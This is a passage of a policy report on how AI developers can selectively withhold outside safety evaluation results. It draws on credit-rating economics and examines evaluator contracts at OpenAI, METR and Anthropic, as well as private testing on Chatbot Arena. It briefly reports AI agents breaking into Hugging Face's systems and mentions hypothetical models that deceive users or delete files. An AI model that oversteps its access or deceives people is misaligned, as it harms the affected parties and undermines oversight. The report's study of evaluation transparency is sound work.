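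Complexity matters because the best-of-n bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the agencies' errors. If that standard deviation is a fifth of a notch for a simple bond, the better of two ratings is too high by about a tenth of a notch on average. If it is two notches for a CDO, the better rating is too high by more than one notch on average. Published ratings would therefore have become more inflated as securities grew more complex, even if agencies had kept the same standards.

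Bolton and colleagues divide investors into two kinds. Sophisticated investors understand the incentives of issuers and agencies, while trusting investors take a published rating at face value and keep their original opinion if they see no rating. Sensible people can be trusting investors. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns has little reason to investigate a rating, and some funds require managers to buy whatever has a good one.

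In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency is right with a known probability. The issuer sees the agencies' reports and pays only for those it publishes. Suppose there are two honest agencies, each right 80% of the time. They will disagree on 32% of investments, and the issuer will then buy the good report and leave the bad one unpublished. A trusting investor who sees only the good report thinks the investment has an 80% chance of being good. The true chance is 50%, because one good and one bad report from equally accurate agencies cancel out. Sophisticated investors know that there are two agencies and infer that the missing report was bad, but the issuer can ignore them and set a price that only trusting investors will pay.

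With a single honest agency, the issuer can hide a bad report but has no good one to publish in its place. Bolton and colleagues found that the market worked better with one honest agency than with two, even though two agencies produce more information. This holds only if a large enough share of investors are trusting, and it reverses if the single agency inflates its ratings while two competing agencies would have been honest. They also found that the market would work better with two agencies if issuers had to buy both ratings, because investors would then see all the information. The number of evaluators is a poor measure of how well informed the public is, because without a rule on publication, each additional evaluator also gives the developer another result to choose from.

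Bolton and colleagues also considered making issuers pay an agency before it gives its opinion. The agency would then have no reason to inflate the rating, since it keeps the fee either way, but the issuer could still ask it not to publish a bad rating. Bolton and colleagues expected ratings shopping to be hard to eliminate even if every paid rating had to be public, because issuers and agencies could still talk informally.

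### Investors who understand but cannot see

Selective release can be a problem even for careful readers. Sangiorgi and Spatt tested this by assuming that every investor is fully rational and every agency honest. In their model, the issuer has a project to finance and knows no more about it than investors do. It can buy a rating from one agency, look at it, and then decide whether to buy a second. Without a good rating, the average project is not worth financing.

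When investors can see which agencies the issuer has paid, unraveling leads the issuer to publish every rating it buys. The agencies compete on price, the issuer buys one rating, and it finances the project only if that rating is high. Sangiorgi and Spatt chose costs so that a second rating would cost more than it adds to the decision, which makes this the best outcome.

When an issuer's contacts with rating agencies are hidden, an issuer that already has a high rating can seek a second. If the second is also high, the issuer publishes both and gets a better price. Otherwise, it hides the second and sells with only the first. The issuer will do this unless the second agency's fee is high enough to deter it. Investors who see one high rating therefore do not know whether the issuer stopped there or is hiding a low one. Dye studied the same uncertainty, but here it results from the issuer's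 own decisions.

In one of Sangiorgi and Spatt's numerical examples, 40% of projects are good, each rating is right 90% of the time, and an issuer with one high rating seeks a second 68% of the time. Good projects always succeed and pay back twice the investment, while bad ones pay nothing. If issuers never hid a rating, a project with a single high rating would fail 14% of the time. With hidden shopping, it would fail 29% of the time.

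Rational investors know that an issuer showing one high rating may be hiding a low one, so they lower their price. For a project that costs 1 to carry out, they would pay 1.71 if they could trust the single high rating, but they pay only 1.43. This price is correct only on average. A project with a hidden low rating is worth 0.8, so investors overpay for it, and the issuer goes ahead with a project that loses money. An issuer that stopped after one rating has a project worth 1.71 but receives only 1.43 because it cannot prove that it never sought a second rating.

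In the example, 2% of projects with two high ratings fail, compared with 14% of projects with one high rating and none hidden. A second good opinion is evidence of quality, so securities with one rating should do worse than those with two even if no issuer shops for ratings. The higher downgrade rate that Benmelech and Dlugosz found for single-rated tranches in structured finance therefore combines this effect with any effect of concealment.

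Judging by the bond yields in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, real investors seem to make a similar correction. But a correction based on suspicion can be wrong, as it seems to have been for the single-rated CDOs in Griffin and colleagues' study.

Sangiorgi and Spatt suggest that making issuers disclose the existence of preliminary ratings may be equivalent to making them disclose the ratings. They also explain why agencies might not volunteer this information. An issuer can discard a hidden rating, which makes it worth more to the issuer than a visible one, so an agency that keeps its contacts secret can charge a higher fee. When they let each agency choose between secrecy and openness, secrecy was an equilibrium and the efficient open outcome was not. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) reaches a related result for a single profit-maximising certifier,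 which chooses an arrangement in which only some sellers obtain information. This leaves buyers with the doubt that Dye described. Both results depend on certifiers wanting fees, so they apply less readily to AI evaluators funded by philanthropy or public money.

Some of the waste in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model may also be specific to ratings. They count the second rating as a loss because one rating is enough to decide whether to finance the project. They compare this to students who sit too many exams because they can retake them and report only their highest mark. But a second safety evaluation of an AI model might find a fault that the first one missed, and the developer might fix it even without publishing the report, so concealment could encourage some useful testing.

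### When a disclosure rule deters testing

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) turned this into an objection to disclosure rules. They showed that a seller who would otherwise test a product and disclose its quality may decline to do so if disclosure is mandatory.

Using the scale from 0 to 1 again, suppose a test costs a developer 0.05 and the developer cares only about readers' estimate of its model. Without a disclosure rule, it can test in secret and decide afterwards whether to publish. If readers estimate silent developers at 0.5, a developer that publishes only results above 0.5 can expect an average estimate of 0.625. The gain of 0.125 is larger than the cost, so every developer tests. Readers can work this out, so they distrust silence, and unraveling leads developers to publish every result.

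Now a regulator requires developers to publish every result. If a developer publishes nothing, readers know it has not run a test, and they estimate its model at 0.5. A developer that does test will also get 0.5 on average, since it must publish whatever it finds. Testing costs 0.05 and does not raise the average estimate, so no developer tests, and readers who saw every result before the rule now see none.

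Under such a rule, a developer may avoid even a free test. Suppose customers accept any model they estimate at 0.4 or better. They estimate an untested model at 0.5 and accept it, whereas testing brings a 40% chance of rejection, so the developer prefers not to test. Before the rule, the developer could not have relied on this, because customers would have suspected it of testing in secret and hiding the result. If customers instead require 0.7, they will reject an untested model, and testing gives it a 30% chance of acceptance. The developer will then test whether or not it has to publish the result.

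The objection is therefore strongest where people readily accept untested products, and weaker in the bond market, where many investors require a rating. This helps explain why Sangiorgi and Spatt, who assume that nobody will finance an unrated project, do not share Matthews and Postlewaite's conclusion. AI developers take part in outside evaluation voluntarily and can usually sell a model without it, so there is a real risk that mandatory disclosure would deter them from it. Requiring them to disclose only that an evaluation took place would not remove this risk, because if unraveling works, a developer with a bad result will end up revealing the result too.

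Where developers already hide many results, a publication rule would have to deter a lot of testing to leave readers with less information. In the example where half of developers have a result, they withhold 41% of those results, so the rule would have to stop more than 41% of testing before readers saw fewer results. The results readers saw would also include bad ones.

Developers also have other reasons to test. Matthews and Postlewaite found that buyers and firms can both prefer buyers to stay uninformed when information about quality arrives only after production decisions and the purchase is too small to affect buyers' other spending. An evaluation before release arrives earlier, while the developer can still retrain the model, add safeguards or delay the launch. Finding a fault before criminals do may be worth far more to the developer than the price of the test. A rule that covered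 every consultation with outside experts could still discourage developers from seeking private advice when their own staff lack expertise. A developer might also run the same test in-house, where a rule about commissioned evaluations would not apply. It could still find and fix the fault, but nobody outside the company would have checked its work.

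## What evaluation contracts let developers withhold

Contracts between developers and evaluators largely determine whether outsiders learn of an AI evaluation and how much of it they can read. Most of these are private. OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts in November 2025, METR has described the terms of a pilot it ran with four developers in early 2026, and Anthropic announced new terms for its evaluators in October 2026.

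### OpenAI's right of approval

OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. An excerpt from one contract lets an evaluator use its findings for non-commercial research, teaching and academic publication, provided it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without permission. The evaluator must also submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

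A non-disclosure agreement normally protects what a company tells its contractor. OpenAI's definition of "Confidential Information" covers facts about its finances, technology and research, as well as the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Suppose a team tests an unreleased model for three weeks and finds that it deceives users in a fifth of trials. Although the team produced this figure itself, the contract treats it as OpenAI's confidential information. The team can't publish the figure without approval or disclose the contract term that prevents publication. It may not even be free to reveal that it tested the model. The excerpts don't list the existence of a testing agreement as confidential, but "any information" about OpenAI's business could include it.

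The restrictions loosen once a model is public. One excerpt exempts results in a non-commercial research publication if they come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. A team that failed to get approval could therefore wait for the launch, repeat its test on the public model and publish the new result. This makes it hard for OpenAI to keep secret a fault that remains in the public model.

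However, the exemption covers only the released version. OpenAI gives evaluators early snapshots of a model, and a result from a snapshot stays confidential if OpenAI releases a later version to the public. GPT-5's biology and cybersecurity testers used versions without safeguards, and a test of the public version can't replace those tests because it measures the model and its safeguards together. Evaluators might also lose access to the chain of thought once they are ordinary customers.

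The same excerpt ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which it protects for as long as they remain trade secrets. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so anything it told testers that July would stay confidential until July 2027. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists a June 2026 evaluation of a successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A two-year-old result would rarely help anyone decide whether to use a model, although it could help a researcher count the results that OpenAI had withheld. It is also unclear how the limit applies to the evaluator's own findings, because the two years start when one party discloses information to the other.

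OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative". They probably come from more than one agreement, since the evaluator is called a "Supplier" in one and there is a reference to a "Researcher" in another. The two-year limit and the exemption for public models may therefore not apply to an evaluator that needs written approval.

OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. If it keeps to that purpose, it will not block an accurate report for being embarrassing. But the approval clause does not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, and even a review for confidentiality alone could block any finding about an unreleased model, because the contract defines all such findings as confidential. The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, do not require it to give reasons, and leave open whether an evaluator may reveal that OpenAI refused approval. The full contracts may cover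 some of these points.

A deadline matters because a delay can have much the same effect as a refusal. The bond issuers in Kronlund's study often postponed a less favourable rating until after they had sold the bond. A developer that took two months to approve a critical report could launch the model in the meantime.

OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so the clause does not ban publication, but these approvals don't show how many reports OpenAI has refused to approve. OpenAI's promise that payment never depends on the results removes one source of pressure on evaluators, but they can still be influenced by the hope of more work. None of the excerpts contains this promise.

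### Silent exit from METR's pilot

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it did not consider the work auditing. Other contracts required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

The companies had no such right over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before planned publication, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits in response to correct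 errors or add information.

METR still let each company withdraw silently until the company approved the use of any of its non-public information. According to METR, the private reports came before that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's view of it and then decide whether to appear in the public report, much as a bond issuer reads a preliminary rating before deciding whether to hire the agency.

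Full control over the text does not protect an evaluator against this kind of selection. Suppose six companies join a similar pilot, and the evaluator scores their safeguards at 80, 75, 70, 65, 40 and 30 out of 100, an average of 60. The two weakest companies read their private reports and leave. The evaluator then writes whatever it likes about the other four, who average 72.5. Every sentence is true and no company has changed the text, but a reader who takes the four to represent all six will overestimate the average score by 12.5 points. The evaluator can't correct that impression without breaking its promise to the two that left.

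METR's report named its four participants and did not rank them, so its conclusions about those four would stand even if a fifth company had withdrawn. The terms mainly limit what readers can infer about other developers. Readers can't tell whether a developer missing from the report left after an unwelcome private report, declined to join, or was never invited. In Dye's analysis, this kind of uncertainty is what allows bad results to stay undisclosed.

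The pilot's terms also let the companies that stayed redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called a "subjective judgment call". The companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. METR assures readers that, apart from the cuts it noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. Readers have to trust its judgment of what was important, because they can't see how much the companies cut.

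METR sometimes left out a claim unfavorable to a company because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". A careful editor might do the same, but the omission would still bias the report if METR kept equally weak claims that were favorable to the companies, and nobody outside can check whether it did. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced its decision to offer a silent exit and its judgment about which redactions to contest. It stood by its conclusions and called for clearer standards in future assessments.

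These admissions make METR's report easier to interpret than one from an evaluator that worked under the same terms but didn't describe them. They also show that a participant's right to leave can influence a report even if no participant uses it. An evaluator that fears losing a participant may accept a redaction, just as a rating agency might raise a grade when a bank threatens to use another agency.

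### Amodei's limits and the terms that followed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's, who would check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes his admission that, in Anthropic's own lengthy reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

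Under Amodei's proposal, the developer could redact four kinds of information from an evaluator's report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists these as security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, and confidential to a third party. The developer could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. This power is much narrower than the one in OpenAI's published approval clause, which does not limit the grounds for refusing approval.

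Much depends on what "commercially sensitive" means. A fact can hurt a company because rivals could copy it, as with a new training method, or because customers would dislike it, as with a model that deletes users' files. Redacting a fact for the second reason means removing it because it is unfavourable, which Amodei's rule forbids. Some facts, though, are sensitive in both ways. Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer monitors only 60% of its agents' work because it is short of computing power. A rival would like to know about the shortage, and the public has an interest in the gap in monitoring. The developer could fairly ask the evaluator to cut the reason, but it would have a much weaker case for cutting the 60% figure.

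Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators were arguing over this kind of overlap in October. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still pressing for tight control over evaluators' publications on October 5. The companies feared that embedded staff might take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

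Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The approval clause OpenAI published in 2025 gives it more control than that. It may have changed its terms since then, or it may hold a wider power than it normally uses. A contract that Reuters saw can still bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

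Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluators on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights, plus access comparable to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier when the tiers were announced, with six staff at Anthropic.

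Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the two sides agreed in advance on the categories of permitted redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples. If those examples are typical, the categories are narrower than a general exception for anything commercially sensitive. Fixing them early also helps, because a developer that writes the categories after reading a draft can shape them to cover the most damaging findings.

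Anthropic's strongest terms do not yet apply to biological weapons, where outside evidence would be especially valuable. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It published a pilot review of the previous report, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its new review. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward. Starting a new partner on limited terms is ordinary, but SecureBio has a reason to be lenient because the company it is reviewing will decide whether to expand those terms.

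Developers can also withhold evidence from the evaluator. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI invited METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to investigate. Reuters reports that the two groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data but did not receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit. If they had finished on schedule, they would have drawn their conclusions from the incomplete set, and readers could not have detected the missing data by looking for redactions.

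OpenAI redacted non-public information from the finished report on the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing, and they stood by their findings. But they also said they had taken into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Without the earlier draft, readers can't easily tell whether the changes in emphasis and tone made the report fairer to OpenAI or softer than the evidence justified.

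An embedded team with continuing access makes some kinds of selection harder. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects good results. With an embedded team, the developer no longer chooses when to be evaluated, though it still chooses the evaluators.

Less is known about other developers' contracts. Google and Meta accepted METR's terms for the pilot, but neither appears to have published contract excerpts as OpenAI has. The heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support for embedded evaluators, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI names the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute as partners but does not say on what terms either may publish. These government institutes' agreements with developers do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether either could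 publish a finding over a developer's objection.

### Good reasons to withhold, and how to recognise them

If a report contains dangerous instructions, that is a good reason to remove those details, but seldom a reason to remove the score. Similarly, an evaluator can usually report a vulnerability in a developer's security without giving enough detail to help an attacker. Once the developer has fixed the vulnerability, that reason for secrecy no longer applies.

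Trade secrets need longer protection. Clubic reports that Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. The company keeps model architecture from METR's embedded team in most cases, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Without some protection, developers would probably show evaluators less, and published reports could be more complete but based on shallower investigations. Developers also face a legal risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that a court may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes or incident reports once a developer has shared them with an evaluator.

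Developers also have a good reason to ask for corrections. An evaluator may misunderstand an unfamiliar system or count a broken test as a failure by the model, and the developer may be the only party able to spot the mistake.

Even honest corrections can bias a result if the developer looks harder for some mistakes than for others. Suppose a model succeeds at 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. The evaluator wrongly records five failures as successes and five successes as failures, so its draft score is also 50. The developer wants a low score, so it checks the recorded successes and finds the five false ones, but it has no similar motive to check the recorded failures. The published score falls to 45, which is less accurate than the draft even though every correction was right. An evaluator can guard against this by rechecking a random sample of all its results whenever the developer finds an error.

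Readers of the published report alone can rarely tell whether a cut was justified or was meant to suppress a finding. "Commercially sensitive" might describe a training method or a result that would put off customers, and the developer can't prove which without revealing the removed text. Readers' best protection is an independent person who has seen that text.

Anthropic let METR check what had been cut from the public version of its report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage people's work. It gave METR the full version and marked each of the five cuts in the public version with a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined the scope of the cuts and Anthropic's stated reasons for them. It also considered whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any of them mattered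 to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found that publishing the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic had justified four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these passages contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could have published part of another passage with little harm to itself.

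This is much better evidence than a developer's own assurance. A reader learns where text was removed and what kind of material it was, and gets an informed opinion on whether the removals matter. But the method works only for text that the developer wrote and then cut. In private correspondence, Anthropic also gave METR information that never appeared in the risk report, and METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included it. A developer that wanted to avoid this kind of check could leave an awkward fact out of the first draft, leaving no redaction to examine.

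Published criticism offers some further reassurance. METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion. A company that suppressed every unfavourable finding would have tried to stop the review's publication. But a company could allow some criticism and still suppress worse findings, and a few critical reports can make a selective record look complete.

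An outsider who notices a gap can't assume that the developer caused it. Under its policy of "differential publishing", Apollo Research may limit the audience for its own work if wider release could speed up AI progress without a matching gain in safety. It leans towards caution in unclear cases because it can rarely undo a publication. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality for sensitive information. The policy covers METR's relationships with developers as well as the information they share with it, so an evaluator's own rules may keep an engagement out of public view.

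## What is known about unpublished AI evaluation results

OpenAI's approval clause and METR's offer of a silent exit show what developers may withhold, but not how often they withhold it. Measuring selective release requires seeing the results that developers kept back, or at least counting the tests that produced them. Researchers have made such a count for a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by popularity, but nobody seems to have published one for commissioned safety evaluations.

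### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site and its operator, formerly LMArena, are now both called Arena. The operator converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that model A's probability of beating model B is A's strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths. Two models with equal scores should each win half their contests against each other, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

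A company can also put an unreleased model on the site under an anonymous label. Visitors vote on it as usual, but the operator gives the score only to the company, which can then release the model or drop it. Such a test is a commissioned evaluation as this report uses the term.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected a random sample of the site's contests from January to March 2025 and tracked which company each anonymous model belonged to. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten over the three months, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. Singh and colleagues consider these figures conservative because they did not search all of the site's specialised leaderboards.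 The paper's conference version adds that the company with 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second.

The researchers could count these tests because ordinary visitors came across the anonymous models. When a safety evaluator tests an unreleased model through a private connection, outsiders cannot count the tests this way.

For earlier periods, Singh and colleagues relied on weaker evidence. One of Google's Gemini models reached the top of the leaderboard on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. The researchers thought a company was unlikely to top the list twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but it does not show how many variants Google tested.

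Singh and colleagues also never saw the private variants' scores. If Meta released one of its 27 variants, the scores of the other 26 stayed private, and nobody outside Meta and the operator knows how far below the released model they scored. The study therefore measured how often companies tested privately but had to estimate how much they gained from doing so.

### How much a company gains by keeping the best score

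To estimate the gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score a company would find as it tested up to 50 of them. The paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but its detailed discussion gives about 50 points for 20. Testing more variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures must come from different assumptions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 100-point figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the 50-point figure implies about 27.

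LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly objects that Singh and colleagues chose the variance arbitrarily, and that the 100-point gain therefore came from their assumption rather than from anything that happened on the site.

Scores also vary both because some variants are better than others and because the votes are noisy. The published score is misleading only to the extent that it reflects noise. If a company tests ten variants and releases the one that visitors really do prefer, its high score is accurate and users get a better model. If the ten variants are identical, the highest score is pure luck, and the released model is no better than the other nine.

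LMArena estimated that luck adds about 11 points when a company tests 50 variants and the model has 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A score from 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average, enough to make an evenly matched model look as if it would win 52% of its contests. Luck adds more when there are fewer votes. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum in Arena's current rules, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high.

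Small gains can still change a model's rank. In March 2025 Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, without telling the operator they were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Those versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

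LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its higher score takes advantage of that noise. With margins of error this wide, the higher-scoring of two identical copies would score about six points too high on average. The gap between the two larger models may partly reflect a real difference in quality, in which case choosing the better one would have helped users too.

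Private testing can also raise scores without selective release, because it lets companies collect visitors' questions and train on them. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of variants they tested from one to three, the share of questions they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They then trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of data from the site. On 500 questions drawn from the site, the copy trained without this data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy trained mostly on it won 49.9% of the time. Training on the data did not improve scores on a general knowledge test. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the 500 questions. If the effect is real, a company could get a flattering score by fitting its model to the test, and publishing every private score would not reveal this. Banks seem to have built CDOs around Moody's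 published model in a similar way.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The researchers ran their experiments with models from Cohere, which competes for places on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its main product. The study's most secure finding is its count of private variants, since LMArena did not dispute that companies privately test many variants.

### What Arena changed

LMArena disputed that the practice was secret or favoured large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, including models that interpret images. That was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI had tested. Singh and colleagues had inferred from the absence of academic laboratories that only some developers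 knew about private testing. LMArena said that larger developers submit more models because they make more. According to The Decoder, LMArena also defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the version that people like best.

The operator still promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The September policy (LMArena, 2025) applies a similar label to any model that a company tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants. It also expressly allows companies to test several variants.

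New votes reduce the bias because nobody used them to select the model. If a model's first 3,000 votes put its score 14 points too high, another 3,000 would cut the error to about seven points, and 27,000 would cut it to less than two. Until then, the label warns readers not to rely on the score.

By April 2026, Arena had also limited what companies could do after release. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena will publish the score. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before its model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

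These rules do not cover private testing. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still gives an unreleased model's results only to the company, which may withdraw the model before the test is complete. Neither version requires anyone to publish how many variants a company tried, so a reader who sees a new model in second place can't tell whether it was the company's only attempt or the best of 27.

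### Why safety evaluations are a different case

Meta's 27 variants were different models tested by the same website, whereas a shadow rating is a second opinion on the same bond. The score of a variant that Meta abandoned therefore gives users little information about the model they can use. But if a developer withholds a finding that its model deceives people and then releases that model, users lose information about the product they are using.

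Safety evaluations also give a developer fewer results to choose from. Volunteers judge the models on Chatbot Arena, so testing another variant there costs a company little. A safety evaluation takes specialists days or weeks, and there are few evaluators to hire. A developer could hardly commission 27 assessments of whether its model can help make a pathogen and publish the most reassuring one. It could more easily commission one assessment for each of several dangers and withhold the worst result.

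Errors on the leaderboard also shrink as the public keeps voting, but a withheld safety result may stay hidden much longer because outsiders often cannot repeat a test of an unreleased version.

Companies also have different motives for withholding safety results than for withholding popularity scores. A company with a low popularity score might lose some customers, while one with a high danger score may have to add safeguards or delay a launch, which gives it more reason to keep the score private. But hiding a danger from the public would look far worse, if it came out, than quietly dropping an unpopular chatbot. It is therefore hard to tell whether companies that withhold dozens of popularity scores also withhold safety results. Meta and Google made heavy use of private testing when the leaderboard offered it, which makes selective release elsewhere more believable but doesn't show how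 common it is.

Later work can make the evidence look broader than it is. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites Singh and colleagues' study as documentation of leaderboard manipulation, then simulates a market in which AI companies, customers and regulators respond to test scores. In the simulation, a company's published score is always the highest it has achieved so far. Dave and colleagues chose this rule to represent how companies report their results. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it isn't independent evidence that companies publish only their best scores, because that behaviour is one of its assumptions.

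### How system cards describe outside testers

Brundage and colleagues found that developers differ in how they report outside evaluations, and that a single developer's reporting also varies from one evaluation to another. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Some cards, including those for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, name the evaluators, and evaluators or developers sometimes publish a fuller account separately. Governments report little about their own tests, although the UK AI Security Institute publishes more than most.

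Brundage and colleagues relied on first-hand experience where they could not cite a published source. They do not give the percentage of system cards that name an outside evaluator or describe what it did, and no later study seems to have measured this percentage.

Brundage and colleagues add that, by some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined. They cite the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on their openness, and *Who evaluates AI's social impacts?*, a 2025 study by Reuel and colleagues. Both differ in scope from a count of commissioned safety evaluations. For example, a company's transparency score could fall because it stopped describing its training data, even if it reported outside safety tests as before.

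Counting the evaluators named in system cards would be useful, but it would not show how many evaluators developers hired in total. If a card names three evaluators, the developer may have hired three or five. Readers also can't work out how many evaluations to expect from developers' published commitments. According to Charnock and colleagues, many developers state in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage severe risks, that they use outside evaluations "where appropriate".

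*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' safety frameworks and found one especially vague. Its developer promised testing by its own security teams "supplemented by external experts", but did not describe the process, the methods or the expertise required. The framework scored 10% on having outsiders repeat the developer's tests of safeguards. The developer also promised to publish a model card, a document similar to a system card, with each new release, but the card had to cover only performance on public benchmarks. The developer could therefore keep both promises without publishing any safety findings from outside experts.

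Developers may report outside tests thinly for reasons other than withholding bad results. Staff who are rushing to finish a card before launch may cut the details of every outside test, good or bad. An evaluator may prefer not to have its methods published, because a developer could then train a model to pass. Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too dangerous to publish, but believe that such reasons fall far short of explaining all the gaps. The remaining gaps could be due to concealment or neglect.

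Distinguishing concealment from brevity would require comparing how a developer reports good results with how it reports bad ones. Suppose a developer's cards describe ten reassuring outside evaluations in full and give ten more a single vague sentence each. The developer is using brevity to hide bad results if six of the second ten were bad, and is just being brief if all of them were good, but the cards would read the same either way. Google DeepMind's habit of leaving its outside assessors unnamed raises the same difficulty, and Brundage and colleagues could not tell whether those assessors are free to discuss their work.

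Sometimes a system card does not describe an outside evaluation because there wasn't one. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and they report that Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic about working with outside assessors. Counting every system card that doesn't mention an outside evaluation as a case of suppression would overstate selective release, especially for the developers that commission the least testing.

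### Unfavourable findings that reached the public

Some adverse findings from outside evaluators become public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out several disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning about the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic published an adverse finding by Apollo Research about an early version of Claude Opus 4, and the UK AI Security Institute published one about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

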